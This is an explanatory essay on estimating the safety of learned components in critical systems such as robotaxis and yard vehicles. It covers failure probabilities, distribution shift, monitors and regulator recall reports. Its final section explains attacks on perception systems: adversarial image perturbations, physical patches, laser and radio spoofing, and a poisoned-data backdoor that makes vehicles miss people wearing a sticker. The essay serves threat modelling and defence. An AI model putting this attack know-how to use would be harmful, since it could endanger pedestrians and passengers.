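# Vulnerable machine-learning components in critical applications and probabilistic evidence of their safety

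## Learned components in critical applications

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from data instead of following instructions written by programmers, as ordinary software does. Engineers choose its general form, and an automatic procedure then adjusts it until its outputs match a collection of examples. Many learned components now work in critical applications, where a failure can kill, injure or do other grave damage. They make mistakes that their makers did not foresee, and people can deliberately make them fail. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system needs to know how likely a dangerous failure is and what evidence supports that estimate.

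Driverless taxis are the most visible case of learned components in a critical application. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In September it opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

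The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), which used a slightly earlier list, reports that most serve radiology, cardiology and neurology. In October, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) reported on newly cleared software that estimates from a heart scan how well blood flows through the coronary arteries. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found evaluations of patient outcomes, such as death or readmission, for only 3 of the 1,357 devices.

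Learned components help factory robots sense their surroundings, locate themselves and coordinate their movements, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The report's example of what could go wrong is a robot that mistakes a worker for an object it should move.

### An invented example: the yard vehicles

This example uses an invented fleet because real systems are too complicated, and their owners disclose too little, for a complete worked calculation. In a freight yard, 50 driverless vehicles haul trailers among people on foot. Each vehicle meets a person in its path 200 times a year, so the fleet has 50 × 200 = 10,000 such meetings a year. Each meeting is a *demand*, an occasion on which a safety function must act, in this case by stopping the vehicle.

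Every vehicle has a neural network that detects people in camera images. It also has a separate laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. Either can trigger the brakes. If the brakes themselves work, a vehicle drives on towards someone only when both the network and the scanner miss. How much the scanner adds depends on whether it tends to miss the same people as the network does. (Needless stops are a separate matter. A vehicle that braked all the time would never fail a demand, and would never move a trailer either.)

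The yard's owner specifies the lanes, speeds, light and weather in which the vehicles are meant to work. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*. Within this domain, a worker in a bright vest at noon appears far more often than one crouching beside a wheel at dusk. The *operational profile* is a probability distribution that gives the frequency of each kind of input in actual use.

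### Fitting a network to examples

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The yard network takes in the brightness of each pixel in an image. Its first layer multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple curve. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on, until the last layer produces a score for "person". The score is meaningless when the weights are random, and training is the search for weights that make it useful.

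For that, engineers collect images and people label them. A *loss function* turns the gap between the network's score and the label into a number, which is large when the network is badly wrong. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

Here $h$ is the network, $x_1$ is the first image, $y_1$ is its label, $L$ is the loss and $m$ is the number of examples, so the expression is the average loss. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower this average. It shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, then repeats this many thousands of times. A large vision network has millions or billions of weights, which nobody chooses individually, and inspecting them after training reveals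 little about where the network will err.

The owner of the yard cares about something else, namely errors on the images that the vehicles will meet at work. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define that error as

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O_p(x)$$

$G$ is the sum of $O_p(x)$, the input's probability under the operational profile, over every possible input $x$ for which the network's answer $N(x)$ differs from the correct answer $f(x)$. They point out that $G$ is the same as the *probability of failure on demand* in IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. This holds only if each input is one demand. A yard vehicle takes many images during a single encounter with a person, so missing the person in one image is not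 yet a failure, but missing them in several consecutive images may well be.

Training minimises the average loss on a sample rather than $G$ itself, because nobody has a list of all possible inputs with their correct answers and probabilities. The National Academies stress that a network can reach zero loss on that sample and still fail on new images. Statistical theory offers bounds on the difference between the sample loss and $G$, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. The most common assumption is that the training data and the data in use come from the same distribution. When they do not, the mismatch is called *distribution shift*.

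### Data in place of a specification

A customer can write down what an ordinary brake controller must do, such as apply full pressure within a stated time after a signal, and a tester can check the controller against that specification. For a learned component, training examples take the place of the written specification, or, in the slogan that Bensalem and colleagues repeat, "data is the new specification".

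Engineers use machine learning largely because nobody can write an explicit rule for the task. For example, nobody can state which arrangements of pixel values show a person, who may be seen from any angle, in any clothing, or half hidden by a trailer.

A specification made of examples always has gaps, because no one can collect every input. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take $256^{10{,}000}$ forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long, and a million labelled images specify the right answer for only a million of them. For all other inputs, the National Academies explain, safety depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an answer between their labels. If the yard network has trained on workers standing and workers bent double, it should also detect a worker who is half bent.

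That often holds, but "between" is hard to define for images, since almost any two photographs are far apart when compared pixel by pixel. Smoothness can also fail between inputs that are very close together. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a learned component gets it wrong, and the alteration can be too small for a person to notice.

The gaps also complicate two checks that safety engineers distinguish. *Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether it is fit for its purpose. Suppose the yard's requirement covers adults on their feet. A network that detects them as often as required passes verification, but it may still fail validation if mechanics in the yard often kneel to check tyres. A reviewer might notice this missing case when reading written requirements, but it is harder to notice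 that it is missing from a million images.

Nobody can specify the right output for every image, but a requirement can still limit how often the output may be wrong. Bensalem and colleagues regard such an error-rate threshold as the relatively straightforward part of specifying an object detector.

### Harm, risk and safety

The National Academies' committee adapted its core definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Risk* combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. *Tolerable risk* is the level that society accepts in a given context, and a system is *safe* when its risk is below that level. The committee uses the word *hazard* without defining it, but the guide defines it as a potential source of harm. In the yard, a moving vehicle with a person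 in front of it is a hazard, a crushed leg is a harm, and the risk depends on how many people the vehicles hit in a year and how badly those people are hurt.

Under these definitions, safety depends on how a system's risk compares with the risk that is tolerable in its setting. No system is free of risk, and the same machine can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. The National Academies observe, for example, that the tolerable risk differs between a commercial and a military flight in the same aircraft. Engineers can estimate how often a vehicle will hit someone, but they cannot work out from that estimate how often is acceptable. That question is for the public, regulators and companies to debate as well as engineers.

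Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety differently, as the reduction of both risk and *epistemic uncertainty*, which is ignorance that more knowledge could in principle remove. Suppose two yards each have a best estimate of one injury every ten years, but the first estimate comes from decades of records and the second from a fortnight of trials. Varshney and Alemzadeh would call the second yard less safe even though the estimates are equal, and it is hard to disagree, since one would rather work in the first. The National Academies' definition can accommodate this point if anyone who claims the risk is below the tolerable level also says how sure the evidence allows them to be.

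The committee considered only physical harm. Its definition of safety excludes unfair decisions, loss of privacy and financial damage, though the committee says these deserve attention too.

Safety covers harm from any cause, while security concerns deliberate interference. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, its perception system had switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the vehicle braked late. No attacker was involved, so this was a failure of safety alone. Had someone disguised the pedestrian to fool the cameras, it would have been a failure of both safety and security. A thief who copies the camera recordings breaches security without hurting anyone. The distinction matters when estimating probabilities, because an operational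 profile can describe how often fog or glare occurs, whereas an attacker chooses the input.

### Failure probabilities and confidence

Probability of failure on demand suits functions that act only when needed, such as stopping for a person. If the yard vehicles fail on 1 demand in 1,000, the fleet will fail about 10 times in its 10,000 demands a year. Other functions, such as flight control, work continuously without separate demands to count, so engineers state a *failure rate per hour*. They can convert between the two measures if they know the demand rate. If each yard vehicle ran 4,000 hours a year, the fleet would run 200,000 hours, and 10 failures a year would be 0.00005 per hour.

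The National Academies compare the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier with the error rate of $10^{-9}$, one in a billion, that engineers commonly expect of safety-critical systems. The committee is right that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this enormous gap alone. However, the two figures use different units. The classifier's errors are counted per photograph, while the $10^{-9}$ rate is, at least in aviation, per flight hour. A vehicle that photographs the same person thirty times before it has to brake has more than one chance to detect them, so an error on one photograph does not necessarily cause a system failure.

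A *confidence level* is a different sort of number altogether. It describes the statistical procedure: how often, over repeated samples, the procedure gives a bound that holds. Suppose testers stage 300 independent meetings between a yard vehicle and a dummy, chosen at random to match the operational profile, and the vehicle stops every time. A vehicle that fails on 1 demand in 100 would come through such a test with probability

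$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If the vehicle's true probability of failure on demand were 1 in 100 or higher, fewer than 5 percent of such test campaigns would end without a failure. The testers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below 1 in 100. The 95 percent describes the test, so the statement does not mean that the vehicle is 95 percent safe or that it fails 5 percent of the time.

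The same 300 successes also support a bound of about 1.5 in 100 with 99 percent confidence. This bound is looser than the original only because the testers want more confidence. To have 99 percent confidence in the original bound, they need about 460 meetings without a failure.

Waymo publishes its rate of crashes with serious injury, regardless of fault, beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026 its rate was zero in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but its cars had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles and only 8.6 million in Atlanta. The human benchmarks are 0.15 such crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.22 in Atlanta. If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, cars exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would have had about a 15 percent chance of a clean record over the Atlanta miles and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance over the Los Angeles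 miles. Only the Los Angeles record therefore rules out, with any confidence, that the cars are as dangerous as human drivers.

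## Failures without an attacker

A learned component can fail in ordinary use, for instance because of fog, an unfamiliar vehicle or a worker in an odd posture. Because these situations arise by chance, engineers can estimate how often the component will fail if they know the conditions of use and how it performs in each.

### Describing the conditions of use

According to SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, an operational design domain can limit weather, place and time of day, and it can require road or traffic features to be present or absent. "Good weather" is too vague a limit, because two engineers can disagree about whether it includes drizzle.

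Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, replaced such phrases with measurable limits for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a free space. They listed the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions that affect each one. They then worked backwards from each hazard to its possible causes and gave every relevant condition a unit and a set of bands. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, twilight runs from 0.0011 to 10.8 lux, and the densest class of fog cuts visibility below 60 metres. They refined the limits with simulated drives, since a speed that is safe in one light may be too fast in another.

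The yard's owner could likewise allow the vehicles to work only at up to 15 kilometres an hour, in at least 10 lux of light, and with visibility of at least 60 metres. A separate operational profile describes how often each permitted condition occurs. Two yards with identical limits can have very different profiles if one works mainly at night. The owner can make a first estimate of the profile from shift rotas, weather records and camera logs, and will need to update it whenever the season or the business changes.

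### The expected error

Nobody can add up the expected error $G$ input by input, but engineers can group the inputs into situations:

$$G = \sum_{s} P(s) \times e(s)$$

$P(s)$ is the share of demands that fall in situation $s$, and $e(s)$ is the error rate there. Suppose the yard's network misses 0.1 percent of people by day and 2 percent at night, where a miss means failing to detect the person throughout the encounter. If a tenth of demands fall at night, the overall error rate is

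$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 0.29\%$$

Now the owner adds night shifts, so that half of the demands fall at night:

$$0.5 \times 0.1\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 1.05\%$$

The expected number of misses over 10,000 demands rises from 29 to 105, even though the component's weights and its error rates by day and at night stay the same. Each time the component misses, only the laser scanner can trigger the brakes. The cause is the simplest form of distribution shift, a change in the mix of day and night, so a failure bound from tests with the old mix does not cover the new one.

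Even a test with the right mix can overlook the problem. Of 300 staged meetings drawn from the original profile, about 30 would take place at night, and the network would detect the dummy in all 30 with probability $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$. More often than not, the testers would see no sign that the network misses the dummy twenty times as often at night.

Bensalem and colleagues split the expected error into three parts according to what could reduce it:

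$$G = \underbrace{(G - G_{\text{best}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{best}} - G^{*})}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{G^{*}}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

$G_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error that the same network design could achieve with any weights, and $G^{*}$ is the lowest that any classifier could achieve on the task. If $G_{\text{best}}$ were 0.17 percent and $G^{*}$ were 0.10 percent in the yard, the total of 0.29 percent would consist of 0.12 percentage points of estimation error, 0.07 of approximation error and 0.10 of irreducible error. Better training reduces estimation error, and a better network design reduces approximation error. Irreducible error comes from ambiguous inputs, such as a dark smudge that one labeller calls a person and another calls a shadow.

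"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading name, because it means only that training can't reduce the error. Bensalem and colleagues note that better data collection can, and a thermal camera might make the person in the smudge easy to recognize. In practice nobody knows $G_{\text{best}}$ or $G^{*}$, but the National Academies suggest plotting accuracy against the number of training examples. If the curve is still rising, more data should help.

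All three parts of the split depend on a single operational profile, so it cannot explain the jump from 0.29 to 1.05 percent. Bensalem and colleagues classify possible shifts in deployment as irreducible uncertainty. That seems too pessimistic for the yard, where engineers could film the night shift and retrain the network.

### How errors arise and stay hidden

**Gaps in the training data.** A network often performs badly in conditions that its training images lack. The National Academies give the example of a robot that became drastically worse at grasping objects when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed. Sorting test results by condition exposes such a gap only if the test data include the condition. Engineers often make a test set by setting aside a random part of the images they have collected, so if nobody filmed in the rain, neither the training set nor the test set includes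 rain. The National Academies therefore want a separate team to specify and collect the test data. Labelling mistakes can go undetected in the same way. If the labellers overlooked crouching workers in both sets, the test does not count it as an error when the network overlooks them too.

**Simulated data that differ from reality.** Engineers simulate scenes that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as someone running out from between two trailers. Simulated skin, cloth and headlight glare never quite match the real ones, so a network can do well on simulated people and worse on real people. Engineers will miss this difference if they test only in the simulator. To measure it, they can rebuild some real scenes in the simulator and compare the error rates on matching images, but they have the fewest real images of the most dangerous scenes.

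**Rare cases sacrificed to common ones.** Because training minimises an average, it can make a network worse in rare situations. Consider a change to the yard network's weights that lowers the error rate by 0.05 percentage points in daylight and raises it by 0.4 points at night. With a tenth of the images from the night, the average still improves slightly:

$$0.9 \times (-0.05) + 0.1 \times 0.4 = -0.005$$

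If half of the demands came at night, the same change would raise the overall error rate by 0.175 points. The National Academies describe this problem in medical imaging, when a system trained on patients at a university hospital moves to a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. Measuring the error rate separately for each group reveals the problem, which a single average hides. Engineers can counter it by giving errors in dangerous situations more weight during training.

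**Spurious cues.** A system that was supposed to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, according to the National Academies. The yard network could fail in the same way if every worker in its training images wore a bright vest, because it could then find people by finding vests. It would pass any test with images from the same yard but miss a visiting driver in a dark coat. Testers can look for such cues by altering the vests or backgrounds in test images and checking whether the score changes, though they can only vary the cues they think of. They can also map which parts of an image influenced the score most, but this is weaker evidence, because a highlight on a worker's chest could come from a network that detects people or one that detects vests.

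**Novel objects.** New objects appear on roads and in yards even when every condition is within the stated limits. A *novelty detector* is meant to raise an alarm when a network's internal representation of an input differs from its representations of familiar ones. The National Academies explain that this is difficult because a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If all the people in the training images were on foot, the yard network may not represent what is under their feet. The novelty detector would then fail to distinguish someone on an electric scooter from a pedestrian, although the scooter moves several times as fast. Testers can hold back a known type of object, such as bicycles, and check whether the alarm sounds when one appears. The result applies to future novelties only if they resemble the ones held back, and nobody can check that before deployment.

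**Overconfident outputs.** A vehicle can slow down when its network's confidence is low, but this works only if the network's probabilities are accurate. They are *calibrated* if, for example, the lane is clear on 99 percent of the occasions when the network gives a 99 percent probability that it is. Testers check this by grouping outputs with similar probabilities and counting how often each group is correct. The count can mislead if they pool different situations. Suppose nine tenths of the yard network's 99 percent outputs occur by day, when 99.9 percent of them are correct, and one tenth at night, when only 90.9 percent are. Overall, 99 percent are correct, so the network looks perfectly calibrated even though one in eleven of these night outputs is wrong. The National Academies report that calibration takes fairly little data, but that those data must closely match the conditions of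 use.

**Unstable learned controllers.** Some learned components steer or brake rather than interpret images. Engineers often train them by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. The National Academies warn that these controllers can become unstable and cause crashes. For instance, a steering controller might overcorrect, so that each correction moves the vehicle to the other side of the lane's centre and leaves it 10 percent further away. An error of 10 centimetres would grow to about 13 centimetres after three corrections and 67 after twenty. A short trial would miss this. Replaying recorded drives would also miss it, because a recording does not change when the controller steers differently. Long runs in which the controller's actions affect what happens next would reveal it.

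### Three kinds of failure in driverless taxis

In its recent recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Waymo distinguishes between failing to recognise something and responding to it badly, but does not state which functions are learned. Recognition almost certainly is, while the choice of response could be learned, programmed or both.

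On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down and then drove on. On the same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles as an interim remedy. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads.

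In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. Waymo said the Bay Area cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By June 29, all its driverless vehicles had new software meant to correct both faults.

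The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more within days of another software update. California barred Waymo from its freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) states that the resulting recall covered all 4,488 vehicles and that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The company stopped using freeways altogether while it worked on a lasting fix.

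It is not clear whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in the spring, but they show that a good average can be weak evidence of safety in a particular situation. Rivers also cites Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure can be true even if the cars handle closed lanes badly, because closed lanes make up a tiny share of the miles they drive.

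Waymo's trouble with school buses also involved a human error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars had already reacted to the bus, so a failure to detect it is an unlikely explanation. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

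Waymo updated its software, but in January 2026 another of its cars passed a bus in Austin while students were boarding. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that an error in remote assistance, in which people help the cars from a distance, had allowed the car to pass (School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing*, 2026). In November, NHTSA began to examine whether the software remedy had worked (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026).

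Engineers need to know which part of a system failed so they can repair the right one. More training images of floods would not have stopped the car that had already detected the water, and a perfect bus detector would not have corrected the remote assistant's mistake.

### Estimates for each situation

If error rates vary this much between situations, a safety estimate should vary too. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method that divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate performance estimate for each. Each estimate has a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as evidence accumulates. The method then combines the estimates into an overall figure, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

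They tested it on a widely used type of object detector, with 10,000 road images that it had not trained on. The detector found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in those images, or about 65 percent. (This is far from a probability of failure on demand, since a distant figure on the pavement counts as much as someone in front of the car.) The results for individual situations were as follows:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
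|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which is 23 percent. The estimate in the table is 25 percent because the method starts from an assumption of even odds, which has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the count:

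$$\frac{5 + 1}{22 + 2} = 0.25$$

The uncertainty is $2/(22+2) = 0.083$. The starting assumption largely determines the estimate when there are very few cases and hardly affects it when there are thousands. The detector missed the only truck in the images of foggy nights, and the method gives an estimated detection rate of one in three, with an uncertainty of 0.67. That is more sensible than concluding from one truck that the detector never detects trucks on foggy nights.

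If the 22 people were independent cases, a detector with a true detection rate of 65 percent would find 5 or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 trials, so detection in fog at dawn or dusk is almost certainly worse than average. However, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate in these conditions runs from about 8 to 45 percent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several people in one photograph share the same fog and light. Herd and colleagues suggest either keeping the system out of such conditions or first collecting more data in them.

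The overall CUBICS estimate for people is 65.3 percent, the same as the simple pooled estimate, but its stated uncertainty is about 21 times as large. This is because the CUBICS calculation includes uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs, while the pooled calculation treats all 24,650 cases as repetitions of one experiment.

Distinguishing more situations requires more test data. Three conditions with two values each make 8 situations, and ten such conditions make 1,024, most of which would contain hardly any test cases. Herd and colleagues also assume that the error rate is roughly constant within each situation. This is less plausible for broad categories such as "fog", which covers both a light haze and a visibility of 20 metres.

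Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's program updates its estimate of how far to trust a car's object detector while the car is driving. It calculates the estimate from the current light, weather and speed, using a network of linked probabilities. Experts supply many of the initial probabilities, so the result depends heavily on their judgement until data from simulation or use replace it.

### When the monitor is wrong

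All these methods, and the rule that a vehicle must not operate outside its domain, require the system to detect what situation it is in. A monitor can use a clock and satellite positioning for this, but it often needs cameras to recognise fog, rain or glare. The National Academies point out that if the monitor interprets the images with a learned component, it will make errors of its own.

Herd and colleagues tested what happens when a system misjudges its surroundings. They mislabelled increasing shares of the clear-day results, up to half, as coming from snowy nights or from fog at dawn or dusk. This raised the estimates for those conditions towards the clear-day figure. Snowy nights had enough data of their own to limit the effect, but in fog even a small share of mislabelled results visibly raised the estimate, so estimates for the rarest conditions are the easiest to distort in this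 way.

A monitor also involves a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose fog affects 1 percent of the yard's demands, and the monitor detects 95 percent of foggy cases but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of clear ones. It would raise true alarms on 0.95 percent of all demands and false alarms on 4.95 percent, so about five alarms in six would be false. The owner would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more fog.

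A monitor can also fail for the same reason as the component it watches. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a supervised driver-assistance system, relies only on cameras to perceive the road. Its monitor should detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines how the system performs in glare, airborne obscurants and similar conditions, and identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

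NHTSA has not yet decided whether this is a safety defect. In March 2026 it moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, which covers 3.2 million vehicles according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. Tesla has developed an update to the monitor, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

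## Manipulation by an attacker

A low error rate in ordinary use does not protect against someone who chooses the input. Suppose the yard's network fails on one image in a million under the operational profile, so its expected error $G$ is 0.000001. Anyone who finds one of those images and can put it in front of the camera can make the network fail every time. Engineers also need to work out what an attacker might want and be able to do.

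### Writing a threat model

A *threat model* is a statement of an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and physical means.

Attacks on perception systems typically aim to hide a real object, make a false one appear, make the system mistake one sign for another, or make an object appear away from its true position. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) distinguish these goals in *SoK*, their review of 48 studies of attacks on driverless vehicles. If an attacker hides a person from a yard vehicle, the vehicle may run that person over. A phantom person makes the vehicle stop, which is mostly a nuisance unless another vehicle is close behind.

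A *white-box* attacker knows the network's design and weights. A *black-box* attacker can only observe what the system does, and a *gray-box* attacker has partial knowledge of the network, such as its design but not its weights.

Access means where the attacker can interfere. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) groups these points into a vision system's data, model and inputs. Physical means are the attacker's tools and the distance and time available for using them.

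The yard's owner might write down two attackers:

| | Thief outside the fence | Contractor who labels images |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop a loaded vehicle beside the fence | Make vehicles miss people who wear a certain sticker |
| Knowledge | The vehicle's make, and how it behaves from a distance | The labelling rules and some of the training images |
| Access | The camera's view of the lane | The training data, but not the finished vehicles |
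| Physical means | Printed boards, a lamp, a projector, a few minutes at night | A sticker, months later |

The table also shows that the thief cannot change pixels inside the vehicle's computer, so a test that does this exaggerates the danger from the thief. The contractor does not need to enter the yard before the day of the attack, and affects all 50 vehicles at once.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to lead a driverless car to a different destination without causing a crash or a traffic offence, perhaps to rob the passenger. The attacker drives ahead in a car with a screen on the back, watches the victim's car through a rear-facing camera and changes the picture on the screen according to how it reacts. In the gray-box version the attacker has the weights of the victim's driving model or a similar one, and in the black-box version the attacker has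 neither. In both versions the attacker cannot see the victim's planned route or live outputs. The attack diverted the victim on 34 of 39 routes in a simulator, and the physical tests used only a small model car.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) assume a much stronger attacker, who has already broken into the vehicle's network and can overwrite steering commands. Their experiments, on small robot cars moving at 1 to 2 metres a second, measure how much damage can follow a break-in, not what someone could do from the roadside with a sticker. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, concludes that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates from different threat models are not directly comparable.

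### Altered inputs, false signals and hidden triggers

**Altered inputs.** Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker who has the weights can instead hold them fixed and adjust an image to raise the loss. A black-box attacker, who doesn't have the weights, can alter the image using a substitute network and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also fools the target.

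A digital attack changes the pixels after the camera has captured them. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) points out that this is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs access to the model's input. A physical attack changes the scene instead, for instance with a sticker on a road sign. The sticker has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so it is usually easy to see, though a passer-by may take it for graffiti. Gupta and Passerone describe less conspicuous methods. In one experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which caused a classifier to label it as 80 km/h. In another, they made reflective patches that affect sign recognition only when headlights shine on them at night.

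**Sensor spoofing.** An attacker can also send a sensor a false signal. A laser scanner measures distance by timing the echoes of its light pulses. Light takes about 67 nanoseconds to reach an object 10 metres away and return, so a false pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the scanner sends its own makes it register an object at that distance. False radio signals can add a phantom vehicle to a radar's output or remove a real one, and false satellite signals can shift a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Strong light or electromagnetic interference can overload a sensor. None of these attacks depends on machine learning, so an attacker could spoof the yard's laser scanner even if it contains none.

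**Poisoned training data.** An attacker who can change the training data can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the trained network make errors. For example, the contractor could add images of people wearing a certain sticker and label them as empty lanes. Training lowers the loss on these images as on all the others, so the network learns to detect people in general but miss those wearing the sticker. Khan and colleagues describe a study in which an ordinary traffic cone triggered errors in lane detection.

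A backdoor can make a vehicle fail to stop for a pedestrian who wears a particular sticker. A test of 300 staged encounters with a dummy will not reveal this backdoor if the dummy never wears the sticker. The vehicle stops every time, and the testers conclude with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 100. That conclusion is sound for ordinary use, in which the sticker never appears, but it does not apply once an attacker supplies the sticker.

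Gupta and Passerone's eight types of attack also include *model extraction*, in which someone copies a network. Copying hurts nobody directly, but a thief who has the weights can prepare white-box attacks, so a breach of confidentiality can weaken safety later.

### Why small changes are enough

A simple score shows how an alteration too faint for a person to notice can fool a network.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. Let each value run from 0 to 1, and let the score for "person" be a weighted sum of them:

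$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{150{,}528}\, x_{150{,}528}$$

Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 47$$

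Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If chance decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the typical movement of the score grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.12$$

The chosen change therefore has $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times the effect of the random one. If the values in ordinary images varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would have a standard deviation of about 1. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so the true spread would be different, but a shift of 47 in the score would probably still be much larger than the difference between an image with a person and one without.

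A patch changes fewer values by larger amounts. If it covers 2 percent of the image and the attacker can change each value there by 0.5, the score can still move by about 15, which is a large change.

Real networks are more complicated than a single weighted sum, but for small changes to an image, a network's score often behaves nearly like one. The weights depend on the image, and a white-box attacker can calculate them.

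An engineer who tested a million images with random noise of this size would almost certainly never see the simple score move by as much as 1, but an attacker could move it by 47 on the first try. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that resistance to random corruption is no evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

### Competing explanations

The calculation shows how a small change can have a large effect, but not why training produces networks that respond so strongly to changes that people ignore. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that the cause is the networks' nearly linear behaviour, but later researchers have proposed other causes.

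In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the right label in ordinary data but that small changes to the input can disrupt. For instance, a faint texture might distinguish clothing from trailer paint in the yard's photographs, though no human looks for it. On this account, the attacker exploits real patterns in the data, and a network that ignored them would lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

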